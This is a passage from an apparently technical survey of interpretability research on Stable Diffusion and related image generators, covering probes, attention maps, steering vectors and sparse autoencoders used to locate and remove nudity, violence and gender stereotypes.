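The failures are perhaps more relevant to stereotypes. For the prompt "a black bird and a green bear", the bear came out black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that "black bear" is a common phrase in the training data, and that the word "black" elsewhere in the prompt was enough to trigger that association. A link between an occupation and a gender could override a prompt in the same way, but they did not study social bias and only mention that their method might reveal it.

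A weakness of Diffusion Lens is that the denoiser draws every picture. The denoiser was trained only on the last layer's output, so it may be unable to draw something that an earlier layer represents in another form. It may also add things that the layer's output doesn't contain. If someone applied Diffusion Lens to "japanese body" and saw nudity from layer 12 onwards, the denoiser could have added it.

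### Rewriting a concept as a sum of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, approached version 2.1 from the other direction. Their method, Conceptor, starts with pictures that the model has made and searches for a mixture of words that would produce them. For the concept "secretary", the software generates 100 pictures of secretaries. It then looks for an artificial word $w^*$ of the form

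$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

where each $w_i$ is the vector for a real word in the text encoder's vocabulary, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $n$ is 50. A small network learns to assign the weights. In training, the software adds noise to the 100 pictures, puts the artificial word into the prompt "a photo of a ...", and adjusts the small network so that the denoiser predicts the noise more accurately. The denoiser and text encoder stay as they were. A second term in the training objective pushes the small network to concentrate the weight on a few words, so that people can read the result.

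| Concept | Some of the words in its mixture |
|---|---|
| Journalist | refugee, jews, stranger |
| Opera singer | overweight, obese, fat |
| Drinking | blonde, cheating, millennials |
| Secretary | wife, girl, ladies, clerk |
| Pastor | gospel, Nigerian, worship |

The mixtures also contained the names of real people. "President" was largely a blend of American presidents, including Obama and Trump, and "rapper" was a blend of famous rappers. The team also looked for the words behind each of 100 pictures of a painter and found at least one famous artist's name for 67 of them, although the prompt named no one.

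The results are fairly stable: when Chefer and colleagues repeated the search with new pictures and new starting weights, about eight of the top ten words stayed the same for concrete concepts and about seven for abstract ones. Across all 50 words, only 51 to 58 per cent stayed the same, so words near the bottom of a list are unreliable. They also lowered the weights of biased words and generated new pictures. In their examples, this changed the gender of the people shown and, in one case, removed the link between opera singers and obesity, so for those concepts the words do correspond to something in the pictures.

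The word "jews" under "journalist" is harder to interpret. Chefer and colleagues present it as a bias that viewers of the pictures might never notice, and finding such biases would be an advantage over counting pictures. But if the word has no visible effect, it is difficult to confirm that the association is real. They found that a word's effect depends on the rest of the mixture. The word "link" alone produces the video game character Link, while in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. The method could also introduce bias, because it chooses only from the 5,000 words that CLIP rates as closest to the average picture of the concept, and an association in CLIP could have helped to put a word on that list. Since the artificial word passes through the text encoder before it reaches the denoiser, the mixture describes the two together, and we can't tell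 from it which of them holds the association.

### Which words affect which parts of a picture

The cross-attention layers of the U-Net offer a more direct view of how the two parts interact. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned the weights that these layers give to each word into heat maps for version 2.0. For word $k$, the heat at position $(x, y)$ is

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde{F}^{(i)}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]$$

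where $\tilde{F}$ is the attention weight, enlarged to the size of the picture. The sum runs over layers $i$, denoising steps $t_j$ and attention heads $\ell$, which are parallel copies of the attention computation with different learned matrices.

The team tested the maps on 100 pictures made from ordinary captions. They outlined the objects by hand and compared each outline with the area where the noun's heat reached at least 40 per cent of its maximum. For common objects, the overlap averaged 64.8 per cent of the two areas combined. A mask over the entire picture would score 20.4 per cent, and networks trained to outline such objects scored 79 to 84 per cent. When the team shuffled the nouns between captions to create unlikely scenes, the maps still scored 60.8 per cent. The maps therefore locate objects reasonably well, though *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions against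 treating them as true outlines.

The heat maps for adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they modified, and when Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed. A nationality adjective might well have the same effect, which would fit the finding that naming a country can alter how much clothing people wear in a picture. *What the DAAM* doesn't test this, but other researchers have used its maps to study social bias, as *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) does for gender.

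A heat map exists only for a word in the prompt, so if a user types "portrait of a nurse" and gets a nude, there is no map for "nude" to inspect. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes a partial workaround. As the model generates random images, the software compares the activations at each attention head with a list of words for visual concepts and records which heads respond most to each concept. The heat maps also don't carry over unchanged to Stable Diffusion 3, because it has no separate cross-attention layers.

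### Objects and depth under the noise

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used probes to find out when version 1.4 sets the layout of a scene. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. They excluded sexual and violent pictures for ethical reasons, along with corrupted pictures and pictures without depth, which left 617. Existing vision models marked the main object in each finished picture and estimated how far away everything was. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes its answer as a weighted sum of the activations, for every step and every self-attention layer (where image positions exchange information). They trained the probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

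The team scored the outlines of the main object with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. At the last step, the probes averaged 0.85 out of 1. The best control probe, trained on a copy of the network with random weights, reached only 0.30, so the original probes depended on something the network had learned. The probes for depth showed a similar gap, with an average error of 0.47 for the trained network and at best 0.95 for the random one.

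The probes worked surprisingly early, already scoring 0.84 by step 5. In one example, a probe traced the main object at step 2, when a person would see almost nothing but noise and the vision model that had supplied the labels couldn't find the object. In another, a probe recovered the depth of a hotel room at step 5, six steps before the vision model for depth could estimate it from the picture.

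If the same were true of harmful content, a monitor could detect it long before a picture existed. Chen and colleagues could not test whether it is, because they had removed harmful pictures from their data.

### Asking a language model about the activations

A probe can be used only for the question it was trained on, but the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle that Yamamoto and colleagues built for version 3.5 Medium takes questions in ordinary language. It combines Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, with a small network that translates the denoiser's activations into input for Llama. At a given layer, these activations form a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 1,536 numbers at each. The small network condenses the grid into 64 vectors, which the software inserts before the question, and Llama then writes an answer. The team trained the small network together with a LoRA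 on Llama and left the image model unchanged. They trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, and each took about nine days on a single processor.

An oracle might score well by guessing, since most skies are blue. To limit this, the team gave each picture-specific question to another language model without the picture or the prompt, and dropped the question if that model guessed the answer with enough confidence. This removed nearly 89,000 question-answer pairs. In the final test, an automatic judge compared the answers with reference answers. These are the results at step 6:

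| What the answering model received | Correct on details in the prompt | Correct on details the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12.2 per cent | 35.9 per cent |
| Activations shuffled between questions | 22.2 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| The half-finished picture (a vision model) | 24.0 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| The right activations (the oracle) | 55.3 per cent | 66.6 per cent |

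The shuffled activations are the most informative control because they have the same format and general statistics as the right ones but come from the wrong picture. They hardly helped with open details, so the 29-point gap between 37.5 and 66.6 per cent must come from information about the particular picture. At the later steps, the oracles did better on open details and about the same on details from the prompt.

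The oracle might also be recovering the prompt from the activations and guessing the rest. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by giving a vision model both the prompt and the half-finished picture, and it did worse than the oracle on open details at every step. On details from the prompt, a language model that read the prompt got 80 to 90 per cent right, so the oracle recovers only part of what the user typed.

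The figures in the table come from a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team added it because the first judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had also written the training questions and might have favoured familiar wording. The two judges agreed on more than 90 per cent of answers, but no people checked their judgements. The team trained each oracle only once and on one image model, and each oracle worked well only near the step it was trained on.

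Yamamoto and colleagues tested no harmful concept. They sorted their questions about open details into 12 categories, including colour, lighting, clothing and the number of objects, but none covers nudity, violence or hate. They also filtered the training prompts. For DiffusionDB, the largest source, they discarded prompts whose picture had scored 0.2 or more on a detector for sexual and other unsafe content, and for two other sources they removed prompts containing keywords that suggested such content. An oracle trained this way might still recognise nudity, but its accuracy on clothing doesn't show whether it would. There is also little evidence on demographic traits. Some training prompts deliberately left out a person's gender, age or ethnicity, but the 12 categories include no separate score for gender or ethnicity.

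Other researchers have tried to detect harmful content during generation. Yamamoto and colleagues cite one method that locates harmful concepts in cross-attention maps and steers the model away from them, and another, Wukong, that detects unsafe pictures early enough to stop the run. They also describe an October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues, which found that in newer transformer denoisers, the vectors for the prompt's words contained a good deal of information about the picture even at early steps. So in these models, finding a concept in the text vectors no longer shows that it came from the text encoder.

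### Why the model may not use what a probe can read

A probe is a separate network, trained separately from the denoiser, so it need not use the activations in the same way. Suppose the activations at one position form a vector $h$, a linear probe computes the score $w \cdot h$, and the next layer computes $Mh$, where $M$ is a matrix of learned weights. There may be a direction $u$ for which $w \cdot u \neq 0$ but $Mu = 0$. Adding $u$ to the activations would then change the probe's score without changing the next layer's output. The probe would correctly detect information that the layer does not use. Real networks are more complicated because activations also feed into later layers, but the same thing can happen approximately.

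A probe may also succeed by detecting a feature that is only correlated with the concept. For example, a probe trained to predict whether a portrait will show a woman could rely on long hair. It would do well on most test portraits, but changing the feature it detects might alter only the hairstyle.

Chen and colleagues found that a probe can still read an object's position from the model's activations after that position has stopped determining where the object will appear. Their probes located the main object about equally well at step 5 and step 15. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output placed the object somewhere new, and continued generating the image with the same prompt and seed. When they did this during the first five steps, the object usually moved. The median overlap between the requested outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46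 if the object had stayed where it was. They report that later changes could not effectively move it.

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the oracle's answers to rank 1,375 components of the denoiser by their estimated effect on five attributes, such as the colour of a door or whether a picture looked like a watercolour. They then ran pairs of prompts that differed in one of these attributes and copied the outputs of the top components from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of four components switched the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, and copying those of 32 did so in 86 per cent. With randomly chosen components, the rates were 7.5 and 12.5 per cent, which suggests that the oracle's answers helped the team find components that affect these attributes in the picture.

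A company that wants to stop a run before it produces a nude needs only a reliable probe, whether or not the denoiser uses the information the probe detects, but a developer who wants the model to draw the person clothed has to find a representation that the denoiser does use.

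## Changing activations to test for sexual and violent content

Researchers look for representations of sexual and violent content that the denoiser actually uses by changing activations during generation and seeing how the picture changes. Most either learn a single vector for a concept and add it at the narrowest layer of the U-Net, or train a sparse autoencoder and turn a few of its features up or down. Both approaches greatly reduce nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures. The evidence on violence is much more limited. Most of the experiments use versions 1.4 and 1.5.

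### Adding a vector in h-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh found that adding a fixed vector in h-space, the U-Net's narrowest layer, can change one recognisable feature of a picture, such as whether a face smiles. Finding the vector for a concept chosen in advance was harder. Some researchers searched h-space for directions with a strong effect and then looked at what each one did, but such a search may never find a direction for nudity. Others trained classifiers on labelled pictures, and needed a new classifier for each concept.

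Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, used the model's own pictures as examples. To learn a vector for "female", they generated pictures with the prompt "a photo of a female face" and added noise to them. The denoiser then had to predict that noise with the prompt "a photo of a face", while the software added a vector $c$ to h-space. Since the new prompt didn't mention sex, $c$ could reduce the error by supplying the missing information. The team kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only $c$:

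$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \sum_{x,\,t} \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^+,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y^-),\, c) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the noisy latent of a picture $x$ made with the full prompt, and $y^-$ is the prompt with the concept left out. The other symbols mean the same as in Stable Diffusion's training formula. To use the finished vector $c$ on a new prompt, the software replaces $h$ with $h + c$ at every denoising step.

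For nudity, the team learned a vector for the opposite concept, which they called "anti-sexual". They generated pictures of "a gorgeous person" with the negative prompt "sexual", which steers the software away from sexual content. They then left out the negative prompt while learning the vector, so that the vector had to reproduce the prompt's effect. They also made an "anti-violence" vector. Learning a vector for sexual content and subtracting it worked less well. The two methods should have had much the same effect if nudity lay along one straight line in h-space, so its representation is probably more complicated.

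Li and colleagues tested the two vectors together on the I2P prompts, with five pictures per prompt. NudeNet and Q16 again labelled the pictures.

| I2P category | Version 1.4, flagged | With both vectors, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 38 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Violence | 44 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Shocking images | 51 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Self-harm | 44 per cent | 28 per cent |
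| Hate | 41 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Harassment | 34 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Illegal activity | 34 per cent | 23 per cent |
| All prompts | 41 per cent | 27 per cent |

The rate for harassment fell by almost half, although neither vector targeted it. The team suggest that sex and violence may underlie the other categories, which is plausible because the same two classifiers judged all seven. The vectors might also make pictures blander in general. The main experiments compare them with the unmodified model and two existing safety methods, not with a random vector of the same length, so they don't rule this out. However, pictures made from everyday captions stayed close to normal, and the score for how well they matched their captions fell only from 31.33 to 31.03.

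The vectors also helped with prompts that ruled out sexual or violent content. Version 1.4 handles negation badly, so "an exciting Halloween party, no violence" may still produce violence. On a set of such prompts, the anti-sexual vector cut the flagged share from 43 to 26 per cent, and the anti-violence vector cut it from 46 to 32 per cent.

A later test found that the method did not reduce nudity on prompts designed to get around safeguards. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, compared it with their own method on the same model. On I2P, the earlier method reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 17.8 to 3.8 per cent. On Ring-A-Bell, a collection of prompts designed to get around safeguards, 94 per cent of the pictures still contained nudity, compared with 88 per cent for the unmodified model.

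The gender vectors give better evidence that one representation serves many prompts. Li and colleagues learned them only from pictures of a "person", then used them on 36 occupations. For each picture, the software added the male or the female vector at random. The team measured imbalance as

$$\Delta = \frac{|\,p - 1/2\,|}{1/2}$$

where $p$ is the share of pictures that CLIP classified as female. The average fell from 0.68 to 0.17. The first figure corresponds to a split of 84 to 16, and the second to one of about 59 to 41. When the team added the word "successful" to the prompts, which tends to produce more men, the average still fell from 0.70 to 0.23. A vector for "running" learned from pictures of dogs likewise worked on cats and people. Because the software itself chose between the two gender vectors, the experiment shows that they can override a stereotype but doesn't show where the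 stereotype comes from, which is what methods such as DiffLens try to trace.

Li and colleagues searched h-space for a vector that would produce a particular effect and found one. This shows that someone can control the concept from h-space, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that inappropriate pictures can be attributed to concepts there. The unmodified model may produce nudity by another route, such as the skip connections that carry information around the narrowest layer.

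### How a sparse autoencoder works

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a target concept. The method assumes that a network can represent many more concepts than a layer has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

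The vector $x$ holds the activations at one position, $z$ holds the feature strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ small. Variants differ, for example, in whether they use ReLU and how they keep features from becoming permanently inactive.

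Suppose a layer has only three numbers and the autoencoder has four features, with these directions:

- bare skin: $(1, 0, 0)$
- red: $(0, 1, 0)$
- water: $(0, 0, 1)$
- sunset over the sea: $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$

Suppose the encoder uses the same four directions, $b$ is zero and $k$ is 2. For the activations $x = (2, 0.1, 1)$, the encoder computes strengths of 2, 0.1, 1 and 0.86. TopK keeps bare skin at 2 and water at 1. The decoder then adds $2 \times (1,0,0)$ and $1 \times (0,0,1)$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x} = (2, 0, 1)$, which omits the 0.1 in $x$.

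To remove bare skin, a researcher sets its strength to zero, and the decoder produces $(0, 0, 1)$. She can add back the reconstruction error, $(0, 0.1, 0)$, so that the edit removes only what she chose to remove. The denoiser then continues from $(0, 0.1, 1)$. In real models the error is larger. For *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two autoencoders on a version 1.5 model, each with 20,480 features for activations of 1,280 numbers. The reconstructions left 18 and 20 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. Adding the error back protects the rest of the picture, but it also restores any trace of the unwanted concept that the error contains.

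Training doesn't name the features. In the example, someone would have to look at the pictures that activate the first feature and decide that they have bare skin in common, or compare how strongly the feature activates on pictures with and without nudity. Most of the disagreement about these methods is about this step.

### When a change takes effect

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied when such changes work during generation. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of version 1.4's 50 denoising steps, using activations from three blocks at and around the U-Net's narrowest layer. To name the features the autoencoders found, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used vision models to outline the objects in them. A feature got an object's name if the area where it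 was active overlapped enough with the object.

Researchers used the named features to predict where objects would appear. Even activations recorded partway through the first denoising step gave a rough layout. For the narrowest layer, the overlap between predicted and final outlines was about 26 per cent of their combined area. That is a modest score, but at this point the model's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable.

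The researchers then changed the features. In the early steps, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. This no longer worked in the middle steps, though in one example a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book. Changing features for a cartoon or painted look rearranged the scene in the early steps without changing the style, while in the middle steps it changed the style and left the objects in place. In the last steps, all of these changes altered small details at most.

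These main experiments used only harmless objects and styles, so they don't show when the model determines whether a figure is clothed. They do show that someone who altered a nudity feature only in the last ten steps might see no change and wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter. Tinaz and colleagues also needed large changes to move objects, which they attribute partly to the U-Net's skip connections. They expect experiments on transformer denoisers to avoid that problem.

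### Removing nudity from the prompt's vectors

Two groups applied autoencoders to the text encoder, so that the denoiser would never receive the sexual content of the prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained theirs on the tenth of the twelve layers in version 1.4's text encoder, with 3,072 features. They didn't choose individual features. They wrote a list of words for the concept, beginning with "naked, nude, bare", passed its vectors $x_C$ through the autoencoder, and subtracted half the result from the vectors of the user's prompt:

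$$x_{\mathrm{steered}} = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(\lambda \cdot \mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big), \qquad \lambda = -0.5$$

ENC is the encoder, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The share of I2P pictures with nudity fell from 17.8 to 0.36 per cent. It fell steadily as the team increased the strength, to 2.59 per cent at $\lambda = -0.1$ and 0.87 per cent at $\lambda = -0.3$. One would expect this steady fall if the subtracted vector did represent nudity. With the other layers the team tried, the share was between 0.45 and 3.85 per cent.

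The I2P figure may overstate how well the method works, because the team trained the autoencoder on the same prompts. To address this, they also tested the method on four sets of adversarial prompts that were not in the training data. Nudity appeared in an average of 87 per cent of the unmodified model's pictures for these prompts, and in 4.3 per cent after the change. An ordinary negative prompt reduced the I2P figure to 0.74 per cent, but on the adversarial prompts it still left nudity in 27 per cent of pictures.

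Steering did little damage to the quality of harmless pictures. Twenty-two volunteers compared 50 pairs of steered and original pictures, and preferred the steered picture 44.7 per cent of the time and the original 44.9 per cent. To reduce violence, the team subtracted the words "violence, blood", and blood disappeared from their example pictures. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion removed slightly more violence but lowered image quality much more.

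Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, selected features more carefully. They used the eighth layer of the same text encoder and a much larger dictionary of 524,288 features. They noted that "nudity" and "person" both involve features for the human body, so switching off everything that "nudity" activates would damage pictures of people in general. They listed the features that "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" activated most strongly, removed any that also appeared on the lists for ordinary concepts, and weakened or reversed only the rest.

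They also used the autoencoder as a classifier to protect ordinary prompts. The classifier measures how far each text vector is from its reconstruction and uses a threshold to decide whether the prompt contains a target concept. If the prompt doesn't contain one, the original vector is left unchanged. In tests with celebrities and artists' styles, the classifier recognised more than 95 per cent of 10,000 prompts from real users as ordinary, given a strong enough setting. The method's small effect on ordinary pictures is therefore partly due to skipping the edit, which makes it weaker evidence that the chosen features represent only nudity.

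On I2P, NudeNet detected 18 exposed body parts after the change, compared with 743 for the unmodified model. The published total for the unmodified model is 73, but this is evidently a misprint because the individual counts add up to 743. Ten of the 18 detections were of male genitals, up from 7 in the unmodified model, so the chosen features covered female nudity very well but did not cover male genitals.

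These experiments show that the text encoder carries enough information about nudity for researchers to remove most of it there. They provide less evidence about the denoiser, which may still be fully able to draw a naked body. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *PEAK* that such methods only break the link between the words and the concept. Tian and colleagues had already argued that changing the text vectors is enough because they largely determine what appears in the picture. That may be true for someone running a service who wants fewer nude pictures, but it doesn't show where the model represents nudity.

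### Removing nudity inside the denoiser

Cywiński and Deja first worked out where in the denoiser to intervene. They switched off the cross-attention blocks of a version 1.5 model one at a time. Without the block called up.1.1, objects came out badly damaged, and without its neighbour up.1.2 the artistic style almost disappeared. They trained one autoencoder on each block, with activations from all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for a concept $c$, they scored every feature $i$ at every step $t$:

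$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c)} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

Here $\mu$ is a feature's average strength, $D_c$ is the set of examples with the concept, and $D_{\neg c}$ is the set without it. A feature that accounts for 4 per cent of all activity on pictures of cats and 0.1 per cent on other pictures would score 0.039. Nearly all features scored close to zero. The team needed an average of 1.9 features for each of 20 objects, and one feature at each step for each of 50 styles.

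They then multiplied the strengths of the chosen features by a negative number. The benchmark's classifier no longer recognised the unwanted object in 84 per cent of pictures, while it still recognised 90 per cent of the other objects. For styles, the figures were 97 and 99 per cent. These January 2025 experiments did not cover nudity. The results are also harder to interpret because the team had to use multipliers between −15 and −30 for cats, dogs and frogs, which push the activations far in the opposite direction. A change that large may remove a cat even if its feature normally plays only a small part in drawing it.

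Jiang and colleagues applied a similar method to nudity in version 1.4, using the same block, up.1.1. They wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except for the nudity and gave each feature $f$ a score for each set of prompts:

$$S_f = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_{t,f}\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f \in \mathcal{T}_t]\right)$$

The first factor is the feature's average strength $Z_{t,f}$ over the $T$ denoising steps. The second is the share of steps at which it belongs to $\mathcal{T}_t$, the group of most active features. The selected features were those that scored above a high cut-off on the nude prompts but not on the matching ones. They distinguished the two kinds of prompt with a mean AUROC above 0.8 throughout generation, and heat maps showed that they were active on the corresponding parts of the body.

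The team then set small groups of features to zero, rather than multiplying them by large negative numbers, and counted the body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from I2P prompts.

| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| 1138 and 861 (armpits) | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| 864 (belly) | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| 608, 478 and 756 (breasts) | 38 | 52 | 7 |
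| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

This is the best evidence in any of these studies that particular internal features help produce nudity in Stable Diffusion. Each group had its largest effect on the body part the heat maps had linked to it, and the groups serve as controls for one another. Switching off feature 864 removed bellies but only 33 of 283 breasts, which suggests that switching off just any active feature isn't enough to disrupt a nude picture.

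Jiang and colleagues say the results confirm control over specific attributes. This is true of the belly feature, but the breast features are less specific. Setting the breast features to zero also removed two thirds of the armpits and three fifths of the bellies. These features may have mixed meanings and represent something like "undressed torso". Or they may represent only breasts, and when the denoiser stops drawing breasts, it may draw a shirt that also covers the armpits and belly. Deciding between these explanations would require testing the features on pictures where only one of the body parts is visible, such as pictures of men at a beach.

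The team then retrained the denoiser to keep the nudity features near zero and the other features as they were, which cut NudeNet's detections from 582 to 6. This result can't be reliably ranked against the 18 detections left by Tian and colleagues. Both teams used version 1.4, the I2P prompts and the same NudeNet threshold, yet they counted 582 and 743 detections for the unmodified model, a far larger gap than the one between 6 and 18. The counts also include feet and armpits, so they overstate how much of the original output was sexual.

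Jiang and colleagues examine features related to violence only qualitatively. Violence may be harder to study this way than nudity because it depends on what people in the picture are doing to each other, while nudity is visible in patches of skin. Blood would be a sensible place to start because it also appears in a particular part of the picture.

### A nudity detector in another image generator

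In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a single feature that detects nudity in SANA-Sprint, an image generator with a transformer denoiser. SANA-Sprint isn't a version of Stable Diffusion, but the result shows what the method can find in a newer type of network. The team chose feature 4867 using 77 generated pictures and tested it on 118 others, where its AUROC was 0.980. People had labelled all the pictures for nudity, and 35 of the test pictures contained nudity.

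To compute an AUROC, one pairs every positive case with every negative case and counts how often the positive one has the higher score. The 35 nude and 83 other pictures form $35 \times 83 = 2{,}905$ pairs. An AUROC of 0.980 means that the feature was more active on the nude picture in about $0.980 \times 2{,}905 \approx 2{,}847$ of these pairs, and less active in about 58. (Ties count as half.)

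That is an excellent result for one feature out of thousands. Choosing the feature on separate pictures was the right precaution, because with so many candidates, some feature would separate 77 pictures well by luck, and such luck rarely carries over to new pictures. The test is small, and by a standard approximation the AUROC is uncertain by about 0.017 in either direction. The pictures also came from controlled prompts, and nude pictures on a public website would be more varied. Xu and colleagues call the result a controlled demonstration and warn against treating the feature as a general content filter.

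The AUROC also doesn't show that SANA-Sprint uses feature 4867 to draw naked bodies. To test that, the team would have to change the feature's activation and see whether the people in the images become clothed.

### Why a good detector may steer poorly

A feature can detect a concept without steering the model toward it. In the autoencoder's equations, the encoder determines which pictures activate a feature, and the decoder direction determines what happens when someone turns the feature up. Training links the encoder and decoder only through the reconstruction. Xu and colleagues cite a study of language models by Arad and colleagues, which distinguished features that respond to a concept from features that make the model produce it.

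Their own steering experiments illustrate the problem with everyday attributes. To make a dress red in a picture, they embedded the phrase "red dress" with a vision-language model and chose the feature whose most activating image patches best matched the phrase. This often selected a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" before matching improved the choice and increased the average effect by 40 per cent in SANA-Sprint, but by only 11 per cent in a second generator. It didn't consistently reduce unwanted changes in the rest of the picture. The team think this may be because they selected features by what activates them rather than by what their directions do to the image.

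For a comparison without an autoencoder, the team also ran the model on a prompt for the edited scene and used the difference between these activations and the original ones as the steering direction. With the better way of choosing features, the best single feature in SANA-Sprint achieved 86 per cent of that direction's effect. So the autoencoder did not improve on simple subtraction, although it does not need activations from the edited scene. The 86 per cent figure is also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best steering strength for each picture afterwards and used the same vision-language model to select features and score the results.

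An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features either. Of the 150 autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained, one reproduced 99.97 per cent of the variation in the activations while using only 1.5 per cent of its features. They found that autoencoders generally used more of their features when the activations were centred before training. Centring also usually improved steering for two of the three types of autoencoder, so part of the problem lies in how researchers train them.

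### Random features and concepts nobody looked for

Cywiński and Deja classified the objects in pictures using either their chosen features or randomly chosen ones, and the random features did far better than guessing. They reasonably take this as a sign that the autoencoder learned meaningful visual features throughout. It also makes a feature's ability to distinguish nude from clothed pictures less impressive than it sounds, since the two kinds of picture differ in many other ways, such as lighting, pose and setting. An AUROC of 0.8 should be compared with what a typical active feature achieves, as well as with the chance level of 0.5.

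Interventions also need a fair random comparison. Most features are inactive at any given position, so setting a few to zero at random would usually do nothing, and almost any chosen feature would look important by comparison. A better control would use features that are about as active as the chosen ones but unrelated to the concept. The groups of body-part features in version 1.4 come close to this.

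Nearly all these studies are also limited to concepts that the researchers had already named. The anti-sexual vector began with the word "sexual", and the text-encoder studies began with lists of words for nudity. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so in principle researchers can inspect all of them. Tinaz and colleagues did label features without choosing a concept first, but their labels are the names of objects that vision models can outline, so the method would not produce labels such as "humiliation" or "threat". Some features also combine things that people would name separately, such as one of theirs that responded mostly to beaches where sea and sand were both visible.

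What an autoencoder learns also depends on its training pictures. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the 50 styles, it removed the styles it had seen in nearly all cases, but the others in only 51 per cent. They present this as evidence that the method generalises, but the failures matter more in a search for concerning material, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may have no good feature for something rare. Rules for selecting features can make this worse. Xu and colleagues leave out any feature that is active in fewer than 64 of their reference pictures, because they need enough examples to tell what it responds to. A search of their index would therefore miss a feature for a kind of abuse that appeared in only ten of those pictures.

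## Tracing how demographic stereotypes enter an image

A stereotype is a pattern across many pictures, so researchers who want to trace one have to explain why a demographic group appears in a certain proportion of them. Some of these proportions are extreme. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) reports that women appear in 5.55 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of a CEO and 97.22 per cent of its pictures of a housekeeper.

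If someone generates a hundred portraits from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", only the starting noise differs between them, so the noise determines which of the doctors are men. But the noise comes from the same distribution for every prompt, so it can't explain why the generated doctors are mostly men and the generated nurses mostly women. With the sampler settings fixed, that difference must come from the text encoder, the denoiser, or both.

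### What the text encoder contributes

CLIP's vectors for occupations already lean male or female. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) compares the vector for each of 12 occupations with the vectors for its male and female versions. "Firefighter" has a cosine similarity of 0.971 with the male version and 0.919 with the female one. "Doctor" leans male much less strongly (0.962 and 0.947), and "nurse" leans female (0.951 and 0.973). "Librarian" leans slightly male even though the job is stereotypically female, so part of the effect may be a general male default. *MoESD* (2024) also reports a clear boundary between the vectors for male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped occupations in two versions of Stable Diffusion.

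*LightFair* (2025) measured this lean for 80 occupations as how much closer the text vector is to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. Occupations with a larger difference had a more lopsided gender balance across 500 generated pictures. *LightFair* also concludes that the denoiser amplifies the lean, because for six occupations the difference was larger among the pictures than among the text vectors. This evidence is weaker, since similarities between texts and similarities between pictures may not be on the same scale.

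*Stable Diffusion Exposed* measures the male default at several stages of image generation. It takes captions containing "person" or "people", makes a feminine and a masculine version of each, and generates images from all three captions using the same starting noise. In version 1.4, the neutral text vectors had an average similarity of 0.931 to the masculine ones and 0.909 to the feminine ones. The finished latents showed the same pattern, with similarities of 0.798 and 0.770. In version 2.0, the gap was only 0.002 between the text vectors but 0.023 between the latents. The denoiser may therefore contribute more to the male default in version 2.0, though the text and latent scales are hard to compare.

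A denoiser can produce an imbalance without any text. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied P2, a face generator that takes no prompt. It generated about three men for every seven women.

### How activation patching works

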